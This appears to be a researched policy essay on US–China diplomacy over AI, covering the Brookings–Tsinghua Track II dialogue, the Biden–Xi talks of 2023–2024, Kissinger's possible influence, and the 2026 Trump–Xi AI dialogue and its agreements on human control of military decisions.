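The dialogue began in October 2019, and three people involved gave different but compatible accounts of its origin. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), spoke at a webinar published as Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). She said that CISS had held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, and that Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about a regular dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped to start it on the American side, feared that the two countries would misread each other's military use of AI if they had no way to discuss it. He also believed that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for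 much of the work, traced the dialogue to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader".

Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, came to lead the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names seventeen people on the Chinese side, including two retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". If any of those were serving officials, the dialogue was closer to Track 1.5 than its title suggests. The American side had some government involvement too, since a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped moderate a session in June 2024.

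Meserole said that the two teams explicitly agreed at the start to keep the talks private and published nothing for several years. They met in third countries. He also considered the dinners and side conversations very important, because they helped members get to know one another before the pandemic forced the group to meet online.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos setting out how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with the ways AI systems fail. American and Chinese planners each have a reason to cut corners if they believe the other side does not understand these failures and will therefore field unsafe weapons quickly. A memo showing that the other side knows the dangers removes that reason. Meserole, who as a founder of the dialogue is not a neutral judge of it, believed the memos had helped to rebut people who wanted to rush military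 AI into service, but he did not point to a decision that changed.

The teams also compiled a glossary. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25, according to Tsinghua CISS. The teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than writing a common one for each term. Brookings explained this approach when they had discussed the first six terms. Xiao said they took encouragement from the five recognized nuclear powers, which had needed ten years to agree on a nuclear glossary. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher, said that the terminology group could still find common ground as substantive talks between the countries became harder.

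Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the war games. She began with simple scenarios to get people away from prepared statements, and found that even the first ones could involve nuclear weapons. In one type, an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident during a conventional war and the players have to prevent escalation. She wrote these so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios. Schneider learned from their choices because each side tended to write about the dangers it feared most.

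The meetings became frequent in 2024. The ninth round took place in Munich in February. More than thirty people took part in the tenth, held in Bali on 16–17 June, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Michael Sellitto of Anthropic spoke there about AI companies and the new official dialogue, which had first met a month earlier. The experts recommended that the governments concentrate on shared concerns and hold more exchanges between technical specialists. The eleventh round, in Venice that October, opened with a session on the risks of advanced AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

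By spring 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should remain under appropriate human control. They also agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this last principle that November, which Shanahan credits to years of Track II talks.

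### Disagreement over advanced AI

The teams had more trouble with the danger that worried Kissinger most, machines that set their own objectives. Ryan Hass, who runs the China program at Brookings, said in January 2025 that his Chinese colleagues seemed more skeptical than the Americans that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Dong said this was because Chinese thought treats intelligence as learning from experience that never reaches a final state, and because Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications. There are exceptions among the companies, such as DeepSeek, whose founder had already made AGI its goal.

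Loss of control is a weak basis for an agreement if Chinese experts think it is remote. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in 2026 by someone who has joined Track II talks, describes Chinese policymakers and industry people as still focused mainly on existing problems such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. But Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that he was hearing Chinese participants call AI too important not to discuss, even though they knew China was behind in some areas. Another American participant, the technology scholar Samm Sacks, heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" in meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. The three may have been listening to different people, and Americans who keep attending such meetings are probably more hopeful than those who stopped.

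### The Thailand meeting was a different series

The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 was separate from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, though both dealt with military AI and used war games. Tsinghua's CISS numbered the rounds of its dialogue, and none falls between Munich in February and Bali in June. DefenseScoop interviewed two American participants in the Thailand meeting but did not name the meeting's convener.

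Two other documents cover the same subjects as the Thailand series. Shanahan said that when he joined, around 2020, the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is such a draft, written over two years by Chinese, American and other experts. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish standards for testing military AI. That December an international group that included Americans and Chinese completed a white paper with 22 recommended practices, summarized in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). One is to set standards for investigating serious incidents, which a participant had described to DefenseScoop as a goal of the talks. The Thailand meeting was therefore very likely part of the process that produced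 the white paper, and perhaps the earlier code, though neither document mentions Thailand.

That participant, a former senior US official who spoke anonymously, described an exercise in which a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a faulty algorithm. The players found that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how it had tested the system. The former official thought this persuaded the Chinese participants, who preferred to discuss broad principles, to go into technical detail. The white paper lends some support to that view, because Chinese experts agreed to detailed practices.

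The talks were not always friendly. In a discussion of error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent and, when the Americans objected, asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" The former official was not sure this was a joke. The former official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because a spy's report might get the Americans' arguments to the Chinese government faster.

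The clearest description of the last step, getting ideas to government, also comes from the Thailand series. Before the trip, the American team went over its plans with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and it was due to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also talk to old colleagues informally, or "debrief over a beer". The former official could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same. The largest gap in all these accounts is on the Chinese side, because the Americans can only guess who in Beijing heard about the talks.

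### From private talks to an official agreement

Sarah Beran and her colleagues used Track II meetings to test terms for restoring military talks, then negotiated those terms officially. Kissinger had expected private thinkers to develop concepts that governments would later adopt, but in this case the ideas came from the government. In July 2023, Kissinger also urged China's defense minister to improve military communication, but nobody has shown that either government used his visit to work out terms.

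Beran did not tell NPR which dialogue her colleagues used, how the Chinese side responded, or whether the terms changed as a result. She was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she has an interest in their reputation. Even if her account is accurate, it does not show that the talks would have stayed frozen without this method, since both governments had other reasons to restart them before the summit.

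### Personal access and institutions

Kissinger's channel appears from the public record to have ended when he died. Allison and Mundie kept up their own contacts, but nobody has disclosed whether the seminar met again. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through Meserole's departure from Brookings, a pandemic and two changes of US president. In mid-2026, Xiao and R. David Edelman appeared together in Geneva to discuss seven years of work.

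The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has also continued its dialogue on the digital economy, whose delegates met for the eighth time in Beijing in October 2025. In the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), they asked both governments for points of contact that would "survive political transitions".

The comparison is less one-sided on expertise. Kissinger's seminar included people who had run leading AI companies, and Mundie reached their Chinese equivalents. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams were stronger on military law, strategy and crisis management, in which technology executives rarely specialize. The National Committee's delegates seem to have felt they needed industry experts. They recommended that leading laboratories and AI safety specialists hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from swings in US–China relations. The little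 that is known of Mundie's exchanges fits part of that description.

Institutions have been much more accountable. Brookings names its funders, and the National Committee publishes its delegates' names and what they agreed. Readers can therefore see that the delegates wanted to replace broad chip restrictions with permits for uses that do not affect national security, and that the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The delegates also wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers, which would rule out some of the sabotage on which Schmidt's deterrence paper relies. Nobody can make such a comparison for the Kissinger–Allison seminar or Mundie's exchanges, because the participants have published no agreed text.

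Kissinger's main advantage was access. Edelman told Brookings that a Track II could never claim more access than official diplomacy, but Kissinger saw a defense minister who had refused to meet his American counterpart. Institutions can sometimes reach top leaders too. On 13 October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the few members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, discussed AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Tim Cook chairs the board, which has existed since 2000. But Ding used the meeting to ask for support for China's new international AI organization, and the visitors declared their commitment to the Chinese market. Executives who depend on that market are not well placed to press Ding on an unwelcome subject.

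### What private talks cannot do

Scott Kennedy told NPR that Track II talks give policymakers "a sort of road map" of the other side's views, red lines and likely reactions. He doubts that the talks can replace political leadership and does not expect them to solve the biggest problems by themselves.

The experience of the Brookings–Tsinghua teams supports his account. Xiao said that dialogue became harder each time new sanctions came out, and she and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions between 2019 and 2024 "progressed haltingly" because of strategic differences. Hass called the progress "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. These admissions are more credible than the same people's claims of success, because the participants had no reason to invent difficulties. Xiao also said she believed the dialogue had met its original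 objectives, but those were to build a channel and mutual understanding among the experts, which the experts can more or less certify themselves.

The number of dialogues makes individual claims of influence even harder to check. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counts twelve Track II dialogues on the subject between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Some people attend more than one, and several of the groups discuss the same ideas. An official who hears a proposal from three groups may not remember which raised it first, and each group can believe it was the source.

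Private talks can probably do least about chips, because a former official can explain why Washington imposed its restrictions, but only the US government can lift them. The Geopolitechs writer lists American restrictions among the Chinese side's main concerns, and the National Committee's delegates expected those on advanced AI chips to continue.

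## Whether these efforts led to the Biden–Xi talks of 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 the two leaders said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger had been asking for talks between the two governments on AI since at least November 2022. Whether he deserves credit for these steps depends on when officials began planning them, how closely they followed his proposals, what they have said since, and whether they would probably have done the same without him.

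### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives AI one sentence, after paragraphs on fentanyl and military communication. The leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through talks between the two governments. The readout then lists ten subjects for working-level consultations, including agriculture and disability issues but not AI.

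Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is only two sentences long and gives no details about who would take part or what they would discuss. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "a modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement on the summit vaguer than the American one. Some people had expected more. The Washington Times (2024) recalled that before the summit there were rumors of a deal to ban AI from various weapons, including nuclear warheads.

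Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that in private at the summit, Xi and Wang Yi seemed to understand that AI required some form of cooperation (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). He believed they were convinced of this in principle and had authorized the talks, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

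Sullivan and Wang arranged the first meeting themselves. They made progress toward a spring date when they met in Bangkok in January 2024, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. In April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would begin within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'*.

### Geneva, May 2024

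The officials met on 14 May. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting and brought officials from the ministries for science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry, so the delegations were poorly suited to discussing military AI.

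American officials had told reporters beforehand that they wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, each country's way of dealing with those risks at home, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). An official said the talks were not meant to promote technical collaboration and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa as *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

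The Chinese delegation tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology exports and proposed joint research and development projects on AI, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Americans had ruled out both. The Foreign Ministry's summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, says that China expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead global governance of AI. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Both governments called the discussion constructive but issued no joint statement.

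Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese officials dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The high hopes don't fit well with the official briefings, where the only stated aim had been an exchange of views. Officials may have been lowering expectations in public, or the four may remember the hopes as higher than they were.

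Sullivan gave the newspaper two reasons for the Chinese response. He said Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said they were less convinced than the Americans that AGI was coming, so they found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claim. He said Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and complain about their own shortage of computing power. But he was describing people at Chinese laboratories, not the officials China sent to Geneva.

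The conflict over the agenda may be enough to explain the result, whichever of them is right. Before the meeting, the United States had ruled out negotiating over chips, the subject China most wanted to negotiate. The two governments did not hold the dialogue again before Biden left office. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

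### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said that armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

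The leaders' sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to launch, not the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform it, and it provides no way to verify compliance. The Los Angeles Times described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders said.

The Lima statement was a bigger change for China than for the United States. In Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024), the defense analyst Paul Scharre noted that the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons use and that China's military had not. The U.S. Institute of Peace described the Lima statement as China's first of this kind.

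Sullivan told reporters that day that "you need to start somewhere", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in this area. A reporter said China had recently refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how China's position had changed. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making.

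In his 2026 essay, Sullivan wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were skeptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be separating itself from Russia by agreeing.

### When officials began planning

Foreign Affairs published *The Path to AI Arms Control* on 13 October 2023, 33 days before the Woodside summit. In *How Biden and Xi, who go back 12 years*, Megerian and Miller (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that the summit was "a year in the making". China-US Focus reported that representatives of both countries had spent months preparing for the AI commitment made there. If the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, the talks on it must also have begun by about the time of the summit, which fits the earlier rumors.

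The White House seems to have taken an interest earlier. An extract on the news aggregator Briefly, *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, describes a planning exercise that Sullivan organized in the Situation Room in 2022. Officials from several agencies considered how an AI arms race with China might lead to trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, and how the government would respond. The extract is a weak source, and preparing for a race is different from planning talks. But if the extract is accurate, Sullivan was working on the problem in the same year that Kissinger proposed his solution at Washington National Cathedral.

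The article therefore came too late to have started the process. Its most specific suggestion was that the presidents meet around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, and officials were already arranging such a meeting. Kissinger and Allison may have chosen the date because they knew or guessed that a meeting was planned.

But Kissinger had begun his campaign well before the article. Anne Neuberger, a White House official, was on the program when he spoke at the cathedral in November 2022. By late April 2023 he was saying that he had presented his plan to American leaders, and AI came up when he met Wang in July. The two governments were preparing for Woodside during that year, so his private advice could have reached them in time. The public record does not show when either government first put AI on the agenda, so it is unclear from the timing whether he acted before the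 officials or alongside them.

### How closely the talks followed the article

If officials had followed Kissinger and Allison's plan, their actions should have included some of its unusual features. The table covers only the article's international proposals, because its ideas about American companies and a national commission are not relevant to the talks with China.

| Proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control* | What the governments did |
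|---|---|
| Biden and Xi hold an extended private conversation about AI, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific meeting | They met that week and discussed AI along with many other subjects |
| Each leader gives his personal view of the risks and says what his country is doing about catastrophic uses | Officials compared their governments' views and safeguards in Geneva; neither readout of Woodside gives the leaders' own views |
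| Each leader explains how he keeps companies from exporting dangers | Neither government reported such a discussion |
| The presidents create an advisory group of scientists and others, without formal government endorsement | They set up talks between serving officials |
| Governments with advanced AI programs negotiate a framework and an agency like the IAEA | They did not begin such negotiations, though the two countries co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations |
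| The article contains no proposal on nuclear launch decisions | Biden and Xi affirmed human control at Lima |

The article's proposals resemble what the governments did only in the parts that anyone might have suggested. AI was an obvious subject once Biden and Xi had decided to meet in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The advisory group was the article's most distinctive idea, and the governments chose something quite different. In his earlier interview with The Economist, Kissinger had proposed that each president appoint a few advisers who could reach each other quickly and meet often. Sullivan and Wang were already doing much the same job. They met in Vienna on 10–11 May 2023 and agreed to maintain what the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) called a "strategic channel of communication". The Economist published the interview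 later that month.

There is a stronger case that Schmidt influenced the Lima statement than that Kissinger did. In 2021 the commission Schmidt chaired recommended that the United States affirm human control over nuclear launches and press China and Russia to do the same. The United States made its pledge the following year and obtained China's agreement in 2024, roughly the order the commission had suggested. But the commission described human control as existing American policy, so officials did not need Schmidt to give them the idea.

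### What officials have said about Kissinger

The best evidence for Kissinger's influence is *On the Passing of Henry A. Kissinger* (Blinken, 2023), a statement Blinken released the day after Kissinger died. In it, Blinken listed himself among the leaders who had sought Kissinger's advice, and wrote that he had done so while traveling to China and "as we shaped our approach to artificial intelligence". He added that Kissinger had been advising on AI up to the final weeks of his life. The same day, Blinken told reporters in Israel that he had received Kissinger's counsel as recently as "about a month ago", according to Axios' *White House treads careful line on Kissinger as critics decry "war criminal"* (2023). That would have been a few weeks after the Foreign Affairs article and shortly before Woodside.

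Blinken's account is far better evidence than Kissinger's own remark that he had spoken to American leaders, because it comes from a serving secretary of state who took the advice. Blinken was also close to the relevant decisions, since he announced the Geneva talks while in Beijing.

But Blinken mentioned China and AI as two separate subjects, and the administration's "approach to artificial intelligence" also included rules for American companies and work with allies. He did not say that Kissinger's advice had led to the talks with Beijing, or what the two men had discussed a month earlier. He was also writing a tribute, where he would naturally emphasize Kissinger's help. The statement shows that Kissinger had access to the government on AI, but not what the government did differently because of him.

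Biden's own tribute contains no such acknowledgment and does not mention AI or China. In *Statement from President Biden on the Passing of Henry Kissinger*, Biden (2023) recalled that the two had often disagreed, and strongly, but praised Kissinger's intellect and said he had continued to offer ideas long after leaving government. At 97 words, the statement was the shortest of 49 official condolences that the news service JNS found on the White House website, according to *Biden's statement on Kissinger's passing appears to be his tersest official condolences*. Kissinger had wanted to persuade both presidents personally, but the evidence of his access on the American side goes no higher than the secretary of state.

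Sullivan has discussed the talks repeatedly without crediting Kissinger. In 2025, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he presented the AI dialogue as part of his own "intensive and deep diplomacy" with Wang. Asked what had informed his thinking about AI, he said that he had met the heads of all the leading laboratories, as well as skeptical technologists, investors and academics, and that demonstrations of the models had made an impression on him. By the time of his 2026 essay, Sullivan was the first holder of a Harvard professorship named after Kissinger. He wrote in the essay that "many commentators" had drawn parallels with nuclear arms control, and he accepted that the analogy had some merit, but he did not name Kissinger.

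Sullivan's omission is some evidence against Kissinger's influence, because he had good opportunities to give credit and some reason to be gracious, but it isn't a denial. None of the interviewers asked about Kissinger, and a former national security adviser has his own reasons to describe the talks as his work. Members of Kissinger's seminar, which included senior people in AI companies, could also have influenced Sullivan without his knowing where their ideas came from.

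Allison was similarly careful about claiming credit. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that he and Kissinger had urged the presidents to hold a serious, extended discussion of AI arms control. He wrote that it gave Kissinger "some satisfaction" when "this happened" at Woodside and the presidents agreed to set up a working group. His account makes the meeting sound more like what he and Kissinger had proposed than the White House's single sentence on AI does. But Allison did not say that their proposal had led to the talks, although he had reason to claim influence for a friend who had just died.

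### Jack Shanahan and the military AI dialogues

Shanahan, the retired general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, makes a much stronger claim for a different group of private citizens. He told NPR that the Lima agreement was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue "on this very topic." A Brookings commentary, *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, credits both the people outside government who sustained the discussion across administrations of both parties and the "quiet and politically risky diplomacy" that then sped it up.

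Biden and Xi's 2024 statement is closer to the experts' discussions than to anything in Kissinger's article. By spring 2024 the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi said nearly the same thing about half a year later. The dialogue had run long enough that it could have influenced both governments, and its Chinese members included retired officers who might have known which officials to brief.

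Shanahan and Brookings both have an interest in the reputation of these talks, though, and the evidence does not support "only possible". The principle was simple, and the United States had adopted it publicly in 2022, so American officials could have proposed it without help. They were pressing for it before Lima. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, called the commitment "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, suggested that China might be willing to talk about AI in nuclear command even though it would not discuss the size of its arsenal.

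China's refusal in Seoul also complicates Shanahan's account. If the reporter in Lima described the document correctly, Beijing rejected it months after Chinese experts had accepted the principle in private. Beijing may have objected to something else in the document, or preferred to make the concession directly to Biden. Either way, the experts' agreement was not enough, and officials still had to negotiate, which Sullivan says took more than a year.

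Track II may also have helped by reducing suspicion. If Sullivan is right that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals as traps, it would have been useful for them to hear from their own experts that the Americans had been discussing the idea sincerely for years. This account is plausible, but to confirm it, someone on the Chinese side would have to say that the experts' reports influenced the decision.

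Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable and wants them to continue, but writes that there is "no substitute" for direct engagement between governments. In an NPR report, Sarah Beran, who was his top China official, described using Track II to test terms for restarting military talks, whose resumption was another result of Woodside. She also talked about the difficulty of discussing AI, but did not say that her colleagues had used Track II to prepare the AI talks.

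### Other reasons for the talks

The Biden administration was trying to compete with China without letting the rivalry turn into a war, and at Woodside it agreed to several lines of communication. A dialogue on AI fits that policy. But the leaders were resuming military contact and cooperation on drugs, whereas an official dialogue on AI was new, so a general wish to reopen channels does not explain why they added it.

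Worldwide alarm about AI in 2023 explains the Biden–Xi talks better than Kissinger and Schmidt's efforts do. *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, links the new dialogue to the popularity of ChatGPT and to public warnings from scientists and companies about losing control of AI. Kissinger was one of many people who gave such warnings that year. Officials who followed the news, or who met the heads of AI companies as Sullivan did, would have heard them without him.

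The British government then held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November, two weeks before Woodside. China joined the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). It had also announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative that autumn. The declaration showed that Beijing was willing to sign a statement on AI with Washington, which must have made the sentence agreed at Woodside easier to write. However, the summit came too late to account for months of bilateral preparation, and it did not require the United States and China to open a separate channel. China had said it preferred to handle AI governance through the United Nations.

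China also had its own reason to agree to talks. An official meeting on AI gave it another place to protest against American chip controls, which it did in Geneva. This motive did not depend on Kissinger's interest in AI.

Together, these explanations fit the dates, the content of the talks and what officials have said, and they leave little about Woodside that only Kissinger's involvement could explain. His advice might still have encouraged an official who was already inclined to propose talks.

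### Causing, hastening and making respectable

The case that Kissinger's circle caused the talks is weak, because there is no public evidence that either government decided to discuss AI only after hearing from him.

Kissinger may have sped up the talks. Blinken consulted him shortly before Woodside, and the AI agreement reached there was so brief that a late push from Blinken could have added it to the summit's outcomes or kept it there. But nobody has said that AI's inclusion was in doubt that autumn, or that it would otherwise have waited for a later summit. After Woodside, Sullivan and Wang took six months to arrange a meeting they had both been told to hold, and Kissinger died near the start of that period.

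The claim that Kissinger made the talks more respectable is better supported, especially on the Chinese side. Judging by Sullivan's remark about traps, an American official who proposed limits on AI would arouse suspicion, but Kissinger was an "old friend" who held no office and had long argued against trying to dominate China. Wang discussed AI with him in July 2023, and four months later Sullivan found that Xi and Wang accepted the general case for cooperation. This order of events fits the claim, and Kissinger was unusually well placed to have this effect, though Wang would have heard the same case from Sullivan and from Chinese scientists.

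The danger Kissinger stressed most was that machines might escape human control, but the Chinese delegation in Geneva treated it as an academic question ten months after his visit. If he had persuaded China's leaders to take it seriously, their officials would probably have shown more interest in discussing it. At most, he may have helped convince them that it was worth talking to the Americans about AI, and when they did, they mainly objected to the restrictions on chips.

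It is hard to find evidence that the Biden administration used Kissinger's name to answer the charge that talking to Beijing about AI was naive, though his name could have offered some protection in Washington. Biden kept his distance from Kissinger, and the official statements from Woodside, Geneva and Lima do not mention him. Blinken acknowledged Kissinger's advice on AI only after Kissinger had died, two weeks after the agreement to hold talks.

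## The Trump–Xi dialogue of 2026 and the part played by unofficial channels

The official talks on AI lapsed after the single meeting in Geneva, and Trump's administration did not revive them until 2026. By then Kissinger had been dead for more than two years. If private diplomacy helped restart the talks, it did so through his former colleagues, other unofficial visitors, or ideas that officials had picked up earlier.

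### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organizations use Mythos to repair their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that by July there were 150 such organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. They call the April announcement "the turning point" in the effort to restart the talks. They also report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* describes a refusal to "Beijing", which makes the request sound more official.

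The timing supports the view that Mythos prompted the talks. Kissinger and Allison's case for talks had been in print for two and a half years, but Trump and Xi agreed to hold them within six weeks of the Mythos announcement. But Trump had planned his trip to Beijing before Mythos appeared, and governments like to have something new to announce at a summit, so the planned summit was also part of the reason for the agreement.

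Mythos also helps to explain why the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side. He had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). He was also already running the trade talks with China, so he had Chinese officials to talk to. His early contact on AI was Liao Min, a vice finance minister. In early May, Washington was still waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart, according to Digital Watch.

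On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He added that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Ferguson made much the same argument in his paper a few weeks later.

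The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran, but not AI. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement, and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls had not come up.

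### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected meetings within four to eight weeks, but it took four months. In July Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Chinese government would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical rather than political talks. That would have been a change from the earlier talks in Geneva. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Rush Doshi, who handled those talks under Biden, complained that Beijing had sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency.

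The trade negotiators ended up handling the AI talks. Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is otherwise about trade and mentions the AI discussion only in its last sentence. Bessent proposed at the meeting that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks again left out chip controls and that Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal.

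Xi accepted it within the week, during a three-day visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a separate channel for incidents, according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's "next exchange" was due by November, and the word "next" suggests that the White House counted the September conversations as the first round. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's foreign ministry kept calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

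The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The presidents met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

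The main result on AI was the understanding about military decisions, which Bessent described in two ways on television the next day. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said, according to AsiaOne, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version is much narrower because it leaves out smaller strikes and the choice of targets once an operation has begun. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves whatever the software recommends.

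Either version covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima commitment in their official summaries, whereas the best evidence for the wording in Shenzhen is one official's interview. Xi's call for human control is more general than what Bessent said, but consistent with it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

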